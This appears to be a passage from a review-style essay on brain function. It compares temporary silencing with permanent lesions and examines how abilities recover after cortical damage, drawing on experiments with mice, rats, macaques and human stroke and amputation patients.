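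Experimenters can limit learned compensation by silencing an area briefly, rarely and at random. But this doesn't prevent correction through existing connections, which can make an area look unimportant even the first time they silence it. To detect this correction, they also need to silence the areas that could be providing it, as Li and colleagues did with both sides of the premotor cortex.

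## Which is the better guide to an area's role, temporary silencing or permanent damage?

Both methods can mislead, silencing by disrupting connected circuits and lesions by giving the animal time to find another way to do the task.

### What each method can show

The best argument for silencing is that it tests the intact brain, which is usually what researchers want to understand. Slonina and colleagues think temporary methods give a clearer view of what an area normally takes part in, rather than what the brain cannot do without it. The area also works normally between sessions, so the regions connected to it don't waste away.

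The argument for lesions is that if an animal can still do something after losing an area, the knowledge it needs can't have existed only in that area. The rats that repeated their own odd routines without motor cortex must have stored those routines somewhere else. This reasoning is very strong if the lesion was complete and the animal had no chance to relearn what it had lost.

A lesion also leaves no activity in the destroyed tissue, while silencing often leaves some neurons firing. Slonina and colleagues suggest that other areas may keep using this activity as input even when it no longer carries reliable information about what the animal sees or hears. Some of the deficit during silencing could then come from this misleading signal.

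### Permissive and instructive roles

A permissive area must be active for a behaviour to occur but supplies none of its content, whereas an instructive area supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs.

Suppose a mouse has to lick when a light appears, and a decision area triggers a lick whenever it receives at least 10 units of input. In the permissive case, the cortex sends 6 units whether or not there is a light, and the midbrain adds 5 when the light appears. The total is 11 with the light and 6 without it, so the mouse licks only when the light appears. If an experimenter silences the cortex, the light produces only 5 units and the mouse stops licking. But if the decision area's threshold then falls to 5, the mouse can do the task again without the cortex.

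In the instructive case, the cortex sends 10 units only when the light appears, and the midbrain again adds 5. Silencing the cortex leaves 5 units, so the mouse fails here too. If the connection from the midbrain then doubles in strength, the light produces 10 units and the mouse recovers.

Silencing therefore causes a deficit whether an area is permissive or instructive, and recovery can follow a lesion in either case, so even doing both experiments may not show which role the area has. Some researchers have proposed that recovery from a lesion shows that an area is permissive. Slonina and colleagues object that the brain is plastic enough for other circuits to take over from an instructive one, and the example supports their objection.

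Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, identifies a more general difficulty. To work out what one part of a circuit contributes, experimenters need to know what the other parts are doing, but they can't hold those parts fixed while they change the first.

### Silencing visual cortex for whole sessions

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Daniel Quintana and colleagues trained mice to lick for water when a striped patch appeared on a screen. They varied the patch's contrast to find the lowest contrast each mouse could reliably detect.

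Researchers removed the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side of the brain in seven mice. The next day, the mice needed much higher visual contrast than before surgery. By days 7 to 10 they had improved substantially, but they were still worse than before surgery. By the end of the experiment, the visual part of the thalamus on the same side had lost many of its neurons. The lasting deficit could therefore come from the missing cortex or from this secondary damage.

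In another 13 mice, the researchers used a virus to make V1 neurons fall silent under blue light. The experiment had three main stages:

1. For six days, the light came on in a random third of trials. The mice did much worse in those trials.
2. For the next six days, the light stayed on for the whole session, which lasted about an hour. The mice recovered much of their sensitivity.
3. The researchers then went back to silencing a third of trials. The deficit returned on the first full day, and by the fourth it was as large as it had been originally.

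It isn't clear how fast the mice recovered in the second stage. According to the main text, their performance on the first full day no longer differed significantly from their performance without silencing, but according to the figure caption, it still did. But by the sixth day, the mice did significantly better than they later did in silenced trials on the first full day of the third stage.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and the default source of visual information for this task. In their view, the mice learn to use another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough, then go back to V1 when it returns. If the mice had switched permanently, scattered silencing should no longer have affected them.

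The researchers also argue that the recovery was not a homeostatic adjustment in an area that V1 merely keeps active. V1 worked normally between sessions, so any such adjustment should have reversed overnight, and the mice should have started each session badly. But their hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one.

This is good evidence against an adjustment that follows V1's activity automatically, but V1 could still be permissive if the adjustment is learned. In the permissive example above, the decision area's threshold falls to 5 while the cortex is silent. When the cortex comes back, its constant 6 units are enough to make the mouse lick even without a light. The mouse earns nothing for these false alarms, so it has reason to raise the threshold again, and then it fails whenever the cortex is silent. If the threshold changes only through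 experience with the task, it will stay low overnight, which is needed to explain the results. A burst of false alarms just after V1 came back would be a sign of this.

The silencing was also incomplete. In separate recordings from three mice, the light reduced V1's firing by 83% during brief silencing and by 76% during 40 minutes of continuous silencing. The mice that recovered might have learned to use the weak signal that remained in V1 rather than a signal from another area. V1 would then still be instructive, but no other area would be substituting for it. Mice partly recovered after lesions, so they do have other routes, but the silenced mice may not have used them.

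One area that V1 might keep active is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that also receives signals from the eyes. In *Preference for concentric orientations in the mouse superior colliculus*, researchers recorded from its surface layers while silencing V1 with light. Activity there changed little, and the neurons still responded selectively to the orientation of lines, so a shutdown of the colliculus is a less likely explanation for the deficit. But V1 sends signals to more than 18 brain areas (Resulaj, 2021, *Projections of the Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*), so it could be keeping a different one active.

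### Hearing a click without auditory cortex

In *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex*, Lee, Weissenberger and colleagues (2024) trained mice to lick when they heard a click. Using light to silence the auditory cortex on both sides made three mice significantly worse at this. Seven other mice, which had lost auditory cortex on both sides before training, learned as quickly as nine intact mice and could detect equally quiet clicks.

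Auditory cortex therefore isn't needed to learn or perform this task. But the lesions came before training, so the experiment doesn't show how a mouse that learned the task with its auditory cortex would perform after losing it. The silencing experiment also lacked a control group that received the light without the light-sensitive protein.

The researchers recorded from 2,649 neurons in the part of the midbrain that receives most of the auditory cortex's signals to that region. Almost half responded differently depending on whether the mouse detected the click. A computer could use this activity to tell detected clicks from missed ones about as well in mice that had lost at least about 95% of their auditory cortex as in intact mice.

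Lee and colleagues consider two explanations for the deficit during silencing. The sudden loss of steady excitation might disrupt other areas that can do the task by themselves. Alternatively, several circuits might support detection, and the brain might need time to switch between them. They argue against the second explanation partly because silencing auditory cortex with muscimol abolishes detection completely, whereas losing one of several working circuits should leave some ability. But an intact brain could rely almost entirely on one circuit even when others are available, as Quintana and colleagues propose for vision. The muscimol may also have spread beyond auditory cortex, as Lee and colleagues note.

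They also argue that if lesioned mice relied more on the midbrain, its activity should have predicted behaviour better than it did in intact mice. This seems to me a weak test of reliance, because other areas can give the midbrain's signal more weight without the signal changing.

In the three of seven lesioned mice that kept an estimated 15–25% of their auditory cortex, midbrain activity predicted behaviour less well than in the mice with larger lesions. Lee and colleagues suggest that a damaged cortex may send out abnormal signals that do more harm than no signals at all. Three mice are too few to establish this, but the same idea could explain a result from other researchers that Quintana and colleagues cite. Mice that had learned to tell tones apart recovered within hours of losing auditory cortex, but not when researchers silenced it with light for the same length of time.

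### Feeling a pole without whisker cortex

In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (2018), Hong, Lacefield and colleagues compared silencing and lesions of the mouse barrel cortex, the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The mice felt for a pole in the dark with one whisker while holding down a lever, which they had to release when they touched the pole.

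Silencing the area with light blocked about 95% of the firing of its excitatory neurons. The mice performed worse but still better than chance. They moved the whisker less vigorously, so they touched the pole less often and more lightly. They also needed a stronger touch to respond.

The researchers then removed barrel cortex on the side opposite the whisker in 11 mice. The mice were impaired the next day but had recovered completely by their second session. Their whisker movements and sensitivity to touch were also back to normal. When the researchers trimmed the whisker, performance fell to chance, so the mice had not switched to another sense.

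Eight other mice rested for three days after surgery. They were still impaired in their first session but recovered over later sessions. If homeostatic regulation alone had restored the behaviour, three days should have been enough, since the other mice had recovered in less time. The mice needed some experience with the task, unlike the rats and finches that recovered their skills without practice.

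But the mice that rested for only one day improved abruptly between the first session and the second, rather than gradually within a session, as they might have if a new circuit were learning the task from the beginning. Hong and colleagues think this favours a temporary disruption of other areas over redundancy. Alternatively, a second route may already have carried the touch signal and taken over after the mice had tried the task once. This would explain why the mice needed experience to recover and why they recovered so quickly.

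Mice that also had damage to the outer part of the striatum did not recover. The striatum may therefore be part of the route the other mice used. Without a group with damage to the striatum alone, we can't tell whether it took over after the lesion or had been essential all along.

Barrel cortex wasn't needed for learning either. Nine of 14 mice that lost it before training learned the task, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice, and the two groups learned at a similar rate. Among the lesioned mice that learned, those with larger lesions learned faster, which fits the idea that partly damaged cortex can be disruptive. During silencing, however, the amount of remaining firing did not predict how well the mice performed.

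Some whisker-guided behavior in mice survives the sudden loss of barrel cortex. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice*, mice ran in the dark and used their whiskers to clear obstacles. Lesions of barrel cortex barely affected this behavior, even on the first day after surgery.

### The same movements, with and without motor cortex

An area's importance can also depend on what else the animal has learned. Mizes and colleagues trained rats to press three levers in a particular order. Six rats practised a single sequence until it was automatic. Seven others followed lights that showed which lever to press next, then repeated the sequence from memory.

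After the researchers destroyed motor cortex on both sides, the rats that had learned a single sequence did worse at first, but all except one returned to their old level within a few days. The exception had learned to reach the levers in an unusually contorted posture. The rats that followed lights or worked from memory fell to around chance (one in 12) and were still impaired after another month of training.

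These rats could press single levers without difficulty, and most of their mistakes were turns toward the wrong lever. A general failure of the circuits that control movement would not produce this pattern. The results suggest that motor cortex supplies information about which movement comes next, so its role in the flexible task is probably instructive.

The seven rats had also practised one fixed sequence in separate sessions. Before surgery, they performed it as quickly and accurately as the rats that had learned nothing else. After surgery, they could no longer perform it, even with further training. Whether this kind of automatic sequence survived the loss of motor cortex therefore depended on whether the rat had also used the same movements in a flexible task.

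Mizes and colleagues built a network model to explain this. One module stood for motor cortex and received the cues. Another stood for the striatum and received signals from motor cortex and feedback about the current movement. It learned to reproduce rewarded movements. If press A always leads to press B, feedback about A is enough to produce B, so the striatum module can gradually take over. If A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, the striatum module also needs the cue, which only the motor cortex module receives.

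When the model learned both tasks, this ambiguity stopped the striatum module from taking over the fixed sequence too. The model shows that the explanation can work, but the researchers acknowledge that its behaviour follows directly from its learning rule and from giving the cues only to motor cortex. They predict that a fixed sequence would not come to depend on motor cortex if the flexible task used different movements, such as nose pokes instead of lever presses. Testing this in rats would be a stronger check on the model.

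### Deficits that last

Silencing and lesions don't always disagree. Slonina and colleagues rated the deficits that researchers had found after disabling auditory cortex:

| Task | Animals | Temporary silencing | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a sound | Rodents | Mild to severe | None |
| Telling pitches apart | Rodents | Mild to severe | None to mild |
| Detecting a short gap in a sound | Rodents | Moderate | Moderate |
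| Telling natural sounds apart | Rodents | Mild to moderate | Moderate |
| Telling apart sounds that change over time | Rodents | Severe | Moderate to severe |
| Locating a sound | Carnivores | Severe | Severe |

The results of temporary silencing and permanent damage differ most for detecting sounds and telling pitches apart, which an animal can do using a single feature of the sound. The results agree better when the animal has to combine information across frequencies or over time. Gap detection is an exception, since Slonina and colleagues class it as a simple task. The ratings come from different laboratories that disabled different amounts of cortex, so small differences between them mean little.

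Even within one ability, such as locating sounds, the deficit depends on the task. Carnivores that have lost auditory cortex have great difficulty walking to the source of a sound, but they are usually only mildly or moderately impaired at telling whether it came from the left or the right. When they walk to the wrong place, it still tends to be on the correct side.

Barrel cortex also matters more for some tasks than for detecting a pole. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* found that mice need it to learn at a normal speed and perform normally when they use their whiskers to judge the width of an opening. *Activity in Barrel Cortex Related to Trace Eyeblink Conditioning* found that animals needed activity there to learn to blink after a touch to a whisker, but not to retain the response.

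When an animal can still do closely related things, as the rats could still press levers, a lasting deficit is the best evidence that the damaged area is instructive. It is weaker evidence when the lesion has also caused degeneration elsewhere, as it did in the mice without V1. If temporary silencing causes the same specific deficit, degeneration can't be the whole explanation.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

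When a behaviour fails during silencing but returns after a lesion, researchers can look for the cause by changing how long or how completely they silence the area. They can keep the area silenced to see whether the animal recovers anyway, then return to brief silencing to see whether the recovery lasts. Varying the dose can help test whether leftover activity is causing the deficit, because more complete silencing should then do less harm. In Otchy and colleagues' rats, larger doses of muscimol did more harm, although they probably also spread further.

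Experimenters could also silence an area gradually over several days. If the area is permissive and the circuits that depend on it can adjust as its activity declines, the animal might never show a deficit. If the area is instructive and has no substitute, the animal should show a deficit however slow the silencing is.

Withholding practice after a lesion helps separate homeostatic recovery from learning. The best comparison is between groups that wait equally long, only one of which practises during the wait. Slonina and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers during silencing may teach the animal another way to solve the task. Withholding or randomising the rewards reduces this risk, but an animal that notices the silencing may then change its strategy on the silenced trials.

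Recording from connected areas can show whether silencing has disrupted them, as it did in the finches. These recordings are harder to interpret when behaviour also changes, because a mouse that stops licking will have different brain activity whatever the cause. Lee and colleagues recorded from lesioned mice partly because those mice still did the task normally. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* also recommends disturbing several areas at once. In Quintana and colleagues' recovered mice, for example, researchers could silence the superior colliculus as well as V1. A new deficit would suggest that the mice had been relying on the colliculus, provided that silencing it in intact mice had little effect.

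Recording from the same place before and after a lesion is also useful. Bray, Clarke and colleagues developed a way to do this with an array of electrodes that stays in the brain. They record from the array, then pass a current between two of its electrodes to destroy the tissue around them. This requires no further surgery, so they can resume recording within minutes. In a pig, a current of 150 microamperes for one minute damaged a cone of cortex 3.5 mm wide at the surface and about 2 mm deep.

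Researchers have made 14 such lesions in three macaques. The surviving electrodes can record neurons near the damage from the first minutes after the lesion, while behavioural tests show when the animal recovers. Detecting diaschisis in a connected area would require a second array there. With both arrays, researchers could see whether distant activity returns before the animal has practised the task or only once it starts doing it again.

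## How do lost abilities return over weeks and months?

A macaque that loses the hand area of its primary motor cortex, a major source of commands to the hand muscles, usually can't pick up small pieces of food with the affected hand at first. Rouiller (2026), in *Is there a correlation between functional recovery of manual dexterity*, describes 13 macaques whose scores on a dexterity test fell to zero and then gradually rose, usually without reaching their old level. This recovery can take months. Homeostatic regulation, which probably restored the finches' song, worked within days and without practice, so the macaques' recovery probably involves slower processes too.

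### The same movement or a new one

An animal that succeeds at a task again may have recovered its old movement or found a new way to get the same result. Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013) used video to distinguish the two in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*. They studied 12 macaques, six with damage to one side of the spinal cord and six with damage to the hand area of motor cortex. The monkeys took food pellets from a board with 25 vertical and 25 horizontal slots, each wide enough for only one finger. The horizontal slots were harder because the monkeys had to turn the wrist as well as grip the pellet.

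The researchers counted the pellets each monkey retrieved in 30 seconds, measured the angle of its wrist and sorted its grasps into types. At the horizontal slots, most monkeys bent the wrist sideways and used a precision grip, pinching the pellet between the tips of the thumb and index finger. Others trapped the pellet against the middle of the index finger, or rotated the arm and approached the pellet from behind.

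Hoogewoud and colleagues call a monkey's return to its original movements "true" recovery and its use of different movements "functional compensation". But the rest of the brain can also compensate when the original movements return, so "new strategy" is a clearer term for the use of different movements.

Three of the six monkeys with motor cortex lesions returned to their old mix of grasps at the horizontal slots and regained 77 to 91% of their earlier scores. The three that changed their grasps regained only 11 to 60%. But at the vertical slots, five of the six changed their grasps and four of those five still regained at least 77%, so a new strategy can evidently work well when the task is easier.

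Whether a movement counts as recovered also depends on what researchers measure. One of the monkeys that returned to its old grasps at the horizontal slots now held its wrist at a different angle, so a researcher who measured only grasp type would conclude that it had recovered its original movement.

Training may affect which kind of recovery occurs. Hoogewoud and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys that trained intensively after a motor cortex lesion tended to regain the precision grip, while untrained monkeys mainly used other grips. But even if an animal moves exactly as it did before, a different part of its brain may be producing the movement.

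### Three ways to restore a movement

Suppose a stroke destroys the patch of motor cortex that controls the fingers. A neighbouring patch that controls the elbow might start to control the fingers too. This would be remapping, which happens when a piece of cortex changes which part of the body or the world it responds to or controls. A more distant area might take over instead, which would be vicariation. Or existing connections from surviving areas to the finger muscles might strengthen.

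These explanations overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that neurons in the elbow patch send 9 units of input to the elbow muscles and 1 to the finger muscles, and that any muscle needs 4 units to move. Stimulating the patch moves only the elbow. If practice raises the input to the fingers to 5 units, stimulation moves the fingers too. An experimenter might then relabel the patch as finger cortex, although practice only strengthened an existing connection.

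*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes an experiment in mice that tested for this difference. Researchers caused a stroke in the patch of cortex that serves one whisker. Before the stroke, some neurons in the neighbouring patches also responded to that whisker. Afterwards, fewer of them responded, and their responses were weaker. Their number later returned to normal, but their responses became strong again only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mice to rely on the remaining one. The number of responsive neurons never rose above its original level to replace those the stroke had killed.

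### Hand maps after a small stroke

The best-known evidence for remapping near damage comes from squirrel monkeys. In *Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery* (1996), Nudo and colleagues caused small strokes that destroyed part of the hand area in motor cortex. They mapped the surrounding cortex by stimulating it with weak currents and noting which part of the body moved.

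In an earlier experiment, monkeys that received no training after similar strokes lost more of their hand map, including parts in undamaged cortex next to the stroke. In the 1996 experiment, the monkeys practised skilled hand movements after the stroke, and this further loss did not occur. In some of them, the hand map even spread into cortex that had previously moved the elbow and shoulder. The monkeys also regained their skill, so Nudo and colleagues suggested that the undamaged motor cortex might play an important part in recovery.

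According to Makin and Krakauer, the untrained monkeys also regained their old dexterity, but they took about two months, compared with three to four weeks for the trained monkeys. Their skill returned while the hand map next to the stroke was shrinking. In another experiment, monkeys that started training later recovered about as well, though their maps also changed differently. An expanded hand map therefore isn't necessary for recovery from a small stroke.

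The larger map might still speed up recovery. The trained monkeys recovered faster, but training could have caused both the faster recovery and the larger map, without the map contributing to the recovery. Makin and Krakauer point to healthy animals whose maps expand as the animals learn a skill, then shrink while the skill remains. They suggest that an expanded map is at best a sign that an animal has trained.

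### Silencing the possible substitute

A more direct way to test whether an area supports a recovered ability is to silence that area after recovery, as Sato and colleagues did in mice that had recovered their eye movements. If the deficit returns, the ability now depends on that area. This dependence is new if silencing the area had little effect before the damage.

Liu and Rouiller (1999), in *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, used a toxin to destroy the hand area of motor cortex on one side in two macaques. The toxin also spread into the neighbouring area that handles touch. The monkeys lost all dexterity in the affected hand within minutes. They began to improve after one to two months, and over the next three to four months they regained about 30% of their earlier dexterity score.

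Nine months after the lesion, stimulating primary motor cortex in either hemisphere did not visibly move the monkeys' recovered hand. Silencing primary motor cortex with muscimol did not affect their regained dexterity either. But when the researchers silenced the premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere, the monkeys lost that dexterity.

Makin and Krakauer regard experiments like this as perhaps the strongest evidence against reorganisation as the cause of recovery. If the remaining motor cortex had taken over control of the hand, silencing it should have brought the deficit back. Premotor cortex already had areas that controlled the hand, so it may not have taken on a new function.

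Later experiments in the same laboratory weaken the first part of this argument. Hoogewoud and colleagues silenced areas in five more monkeys after recovery and reanalysed the data from Liu and Rouiller's two. Besides counting pellets, they measured how long each monkey took to get a pellet out of the slot after first touching it. The table shows how many monkeys became slower with the affected hand:

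| Silenced area on the damaged side | Horizontal slots | Vertical slots |
|---|---|---|
| Primary motor cortex in and around the lesion | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Upper (dorsal) premotor cortex | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Lower (ventral) premotor cortex | 2 of 5, unclear in 1 | 1 of 5, unclear in 1 |

The seventh monkey had both premotor areas silenced together and became slower only at the horizontal slots.

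Silencing primary motor cortex slowed even Liu and Rouiller's two original monkeys at the horizontal slots. The original analysis had counted only the total pellets retrieved, and these monkeys already retrieved so few that a further drop would have been hard to see. Their lesions were also larger than most of the other monkeys', leaving less motor cortex that could contribute to recovery. Hoogewoud and colleagues suggest that recovery depends more on premotor cortex when the lesion is large and more on the surrounding motor cortex when it is small.

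However, these results don't show that elbow cortex became hand cortex. In five of the monkeys, parts of the original hand area had survived, and the researchers deliberately injected the drug there. These parts may have kept their original function. So although Makin and Krakauer can't cite a lack of effect in motor cortex as evidence, their broader claim that recovery draws on existing abilities could still be right.

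The case for a change in premotor cortex is stronger. Hoogewoud and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which silencing upper premotor cortex in intact monkeys did not affect their dexterity. After the lesions, silencing it usually did. But this area may have helped control the hand before the lesions too, with motor cortex compensating when it was silenced. Premotor cortex also influences the hand partly through primary motor cortex, so silencing it could have an off-target effect on the surviving hand area.

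Recovery can depend on different brain areas at different times. Murata and Higo (2015) conclude in *Temporal plasticity involved in recovery from manual dexterity deficit after motor cortex lesion* that in macaques, lower premotor cortex is important soon after dexterity returns, while motor cortex around the lesion matters more later. RIKEN (2015), one of the Japanese institutes involved, says in a statement on this work that silencing the cortex around the lesion late in recovery impaired only the precision grip, whereas silencing it before the lesion had impaired other grips. This is stronger evidence for remapping than a larger map, because it shows a change in what the area is needed for. Stronger existing connections could still have caused the change.

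Recovery can also come to depend on the opposite hemisphere. In Kato, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques*, two monkeys had strokes in the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that carries movement commands down from the cortex. The researchers used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen while the monkeys picked up food. After recovery, activity had risen most in lower premotor cortex, on the damaged side in one monkey and on the undamaged side in the other:

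| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage within the internal capsule | 38.4 mm³ | 117.6 mm³ |
| Precision grip at the end of recovery, compared with before | 91% | 64% |
| Hemisphere with the largest increase in activity | Damaged | Undamaged |

Silencing the more active area brought back a deficit in each monkey's affected right hand. In Monkey 2, the drug was in the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand, yet the left hand worked normally. A general disturbance of movement is therefore unlikely to explain the deficit. Silencing the matching area on Monkey 2's damaged side had only a slight effect that was not statistically significant.

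Two monkeys are too few to establish that an animal with fewer surviving fibres on one side relies more on the other, though the idea is plausible. The experiment also shows why researchers need to follow scans with silencing. Moreau-Debord and colleagues found that premotor neurons in both hemispheres changed their firing within half an hour of motor cortex being silenced, too soon for any slow takeover. Unusual activity after a stroke may therefore be diaschisis rather than compensation.

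### Did the area acquire a new function?

Makin and Krakauer argue that no area of cortex takes on a new function after damage or loss of input. They accept that connections strengthen and that people and animals learn. They count a change as reorganisation only if the area receives a new input or produces a new output, it performs a computation that it can't perform in a normal brain, and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour. They reviewed the classic cases and found none that convincingly met all these conditions.

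Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed an orderly map of line orientation, like the one in visual cortex. When the researchers later destroyed the auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer respond properly to lights they saw through the rerouted pathway.

Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a light is a simple task that auditory and visual cortex may both be able to do, since they have similar internal wiring. The experiment didn't test whether the ferrets could use the map of orientations, so it leaves open whether their auditory cortex had acquired a more specifically visual function.

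Similar experiments used cooling to compare hearing cats with three cats deafened soon after birth. In the hearing cats, cooling one auditory area on one side of the brain impaired their ability to locate sounds on the opposite side, but not their ability to locate things by sight. In the deaf cats, cooling the same area almost abolished their ability to locate things by sight on the opposite side. Cooling a visual area had this effect in both groups, so the deaf cats still needed their visual cortex.

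By the usual definition, this looks like vicariation, because a visual ability depends on an area that it doesn't depend on in hearing cats. But Makin and Krakauer think the area's function is to locate things, whichever sense supplies the information. Some of its neurons respond to visual stimuli even in hearing cats, and deafness increases their number.

Much of the dispute in this case depends on how broadly one defines an area's function, though Makin and Krakauer deny that it is just about words. The area has gained a new function if its original one was locating sounds, but not if it was locating things in general. Their view is hard to refute, because one can attribute almost anything an area does after damage to an ability it already had. To test it fairly, researchers would need to establish what the area can do before the damage.

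Sometimes a brain map seems to change only because of how researchers draw it. They usually label each patch of the touch area by its strongest response. Suppose a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger, 6 to the middle finger and 4 to the thumb, so they label it "index finger". If they numb that finger, the strongest remaining response is to the middle finger, which seems to have taken over the patch even though the patch's response to it is still 6.

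Makin and Krakauer describe a brain-scanning experiment in which a nerve block numbed the index finger, and the neighbouring fingers then appeared to take over its area of the brain. But the researchers got a statistically identical map from scans taken before the block when they left the index finger out of the comparison, so the map alone did not show that the brain had reorganised.

This can't explain every case of remapping. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, a paper on rehabilitation, recounts how Pons and colleagues studied monkeys whose arm had lost all sensation. The arm's entire area of the cortical map had come to respond to the face, across 10 to 14 mm of cortex, which Pons and colleagues called "massive cortical reorganization". Earlier work on single fingers had suggested that remapping was limited to about 2 mm, a distance that slightly denser branching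 of existing fibres could explain.

Later experiments suggest that the main change happened below the cortex. The hand area stopped responding to the face when researchers silenced the part of the brainstem that normally relays touch from the hand, but not when they silenced the cortex's own face area. Signals from the face had apparently crossed into the hand's pathway in the brainstem and then travelled to the cortex by the usual route. So the cortex remapped, in the sense that it responded to a different part of the body, without rewiring itself. The response does not show that the monkeys used the area to feel their faces.

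Nearly all earlier studies of human amputees had compared them with other people, so nobody knew what the amputees' own brain maps had looked like before surgery. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards. The last scans were six months, 18 months and five years after surgery. The participants moved their fingers in the scanner before the operation, and afterwards tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel. They also pursed their lips, because earlier studies had reported that the lip area of the map spreads into the area for a missing hand.

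The maps of the hand and lips stayed largely the same, and lip activity did not spread into the hand area. At six months, the pattern of activity for each finger correlated strongly with its pattern before surgery (0.68 to 0.91). The researchers also trained a computer program to recognise finger movements from the earlier scans. It identified phantom finger movements in the final scans with accuracies of 89%, 90% and 67%, all clearly above chance. The lowest figure came from the participant scanned after five years, who had already had trouble moving the hand before surgery.

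This is the best evidence so far that losing an arm doesn't cause large changes in an adult's body map. Some measurements suggested that activity had become slightly less specific to individual fingers, but these changes were small and inconsistent. The study had only three participants, so it doesn't rule out changes in other people's maps, and Schone and colleagues mention remapping in children. They also acknowledge a reply from other researchers, who think an old map can survive alongside a new one, so that a hand area could still respond to attempted hand movements while starting to respond to the face. The lip scans are evidence against this in these three people, at least for lip movements.

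Unlike a stroke, which kills the cortex itself, amputating a hand leaves the cortex that controlled it alive, and the brain can still send that cortex signals about intended movements. A stable map after amputation therefore doesn't show what the surviving cortex around a stroke can do.

### The undamaged hemisphere

After a stroke in one hemisphere, the matching areas in the other could help restore lost abilities. Researchers have mainly studied this in aphasia, a loss of language usually due to left-hemisphere damage, and in neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, usually due to right-hemisphere damage. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten (2016), in *Let thy left brain know what thy right brain doeth*, review evidence that the undamaged hemisphere can help or hinder recovery from both.

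Some patients recovering from aphasia get worse again after a second stroke, this time in the right hemisphere. This resembles the silencing experiments in monkeys and suggests that the right hemisphere had contributed to the recovery. But as von Monakow knew, damage to the right hemisphere can temporarily impair speech even in people with an intact left hemisphere, so the relapse alone doesn't prove that the right hemisphere contributed.

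Coslett and Monsul (1994) ran a more controlled test on a patient who had partly recovered the ability to read after a stroke. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt each hemisphere in turn. Disrupting the right hemisphere impaired the patient's reading aloud, but disrupting the left did not. This is good evidence that the recovered reading depended on the right hemisphere, though only in one person.

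Researchers have reported that patients with aphasia name things better after magnetic stimulation that suppresses the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's region, but also after stimulation that excites it. This suggests that the area neither always helps naming nor always interferes with it. The patients may have differed in how much of their left-hemisphere language network survived, and activity in the two hemispheres also changes as aphasia improves.

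The right hemisphere can support language without learning it from scratch. Makin and Krakauer point out that parts of the right hemisphere respond to language in healthy people, though less strongly than the matching parts on the left. In some children who had a stroke around birth, and in a person born without a left temporal lobe, language relies on these areas. Adults who lose the left-hemisphere language areas usually recover much less. It's unclear whether this is because young brains learn more easily or because the two hemispheres have become more different by adulthood.

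Differences between adults may also affect recovery. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten describe a study by Forkel and colleagues (2014) of 16 patients with left-hemisphere strokes. Patients whose language pathways were more evenly divided between the hemispheres were more likely to recover, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and lesion size. This supports the idea that recovery draws on connections that existed before the stroke.

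In neglect, an overactive left hemisphere may pull attention to the right and make it harder to notice things on the left. When Koch and colleagues (2008) used magnetic stimulation to suppress parts of the left hemisphere, patients got better at finding and crossing out targets on a page. Yet in patients with lasting neglect, metabolism is often low in both hemispheres, and those who recover tend to regain normal metabolism in both. The left hemisphere may therefore hinder patients early on and help them later, although its return to normal could also be a result of recovery rather than a cause.

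Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten propose that the left hemisphere can help patients recover from neglect only if it still receives information from the right. Otherwise it has little information about the left side of the world and directs attention even further to the right. They cite a study by Lunven and colleagues (2015) of 45 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Of the 27 who had neglect within the first three months, only 10 had recovered when the researchers retested them more than a year after the stroke. The patients who still had neglect had damage at the back of the corpus callosum, where fibres connect the visual and parietal areas of the two hemispheres.

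This finding fits their proposal but is only a correlation. Researchers could test it by briefly suppressing the left hemisphere in patients with and without damage to these fibres. Suppression should reduce neglect in patients whose left hemisphere is cut off from the right, but bring back some neglect in patients who have recovered with the connection intact.

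## Why does some damage leave behaviour intact?

Monkeys that lose the hand area of motor cortex fail at first and recover later. After other damage, researchers find no deficit, even at the first test. One possible reason is that the rest of the brain could already produce the behaviour.

### Copies and alternatives

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished two ways a function can survive damage, redundancy and degeneracy. In redundancy, several copies of the same structure perform the same function. For example, a cell with two identical copies of a gene can often lose one and still make enough of the protein. In degeneracy, different structures perform the same function. Edelman and Gally stressed that these structures, unlike exact copies, may do the same thing in one situation and different things in another.

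*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes a clear case of degeneracy in crabs, which grind their food with teeth inside the stomach. A small network of neurons produces the grinding rhythm. In a 2021 experiment, Powell and colleagues started the rhythm either by stimulating a neuron that signals to the network or by applying a peptide, a small signalling molecule. The two rhythms were similar but relied on different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected them differently, even though it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times, but input from a sense organ that detects movement affected them similarly.

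Copies of a structure share its weaknesses, so a poison that stops one will stop the others. A stroke destroys the tissue in one place, so a distant copy is as useful against it as a different structure that does the same job.

### Losing two areas at once

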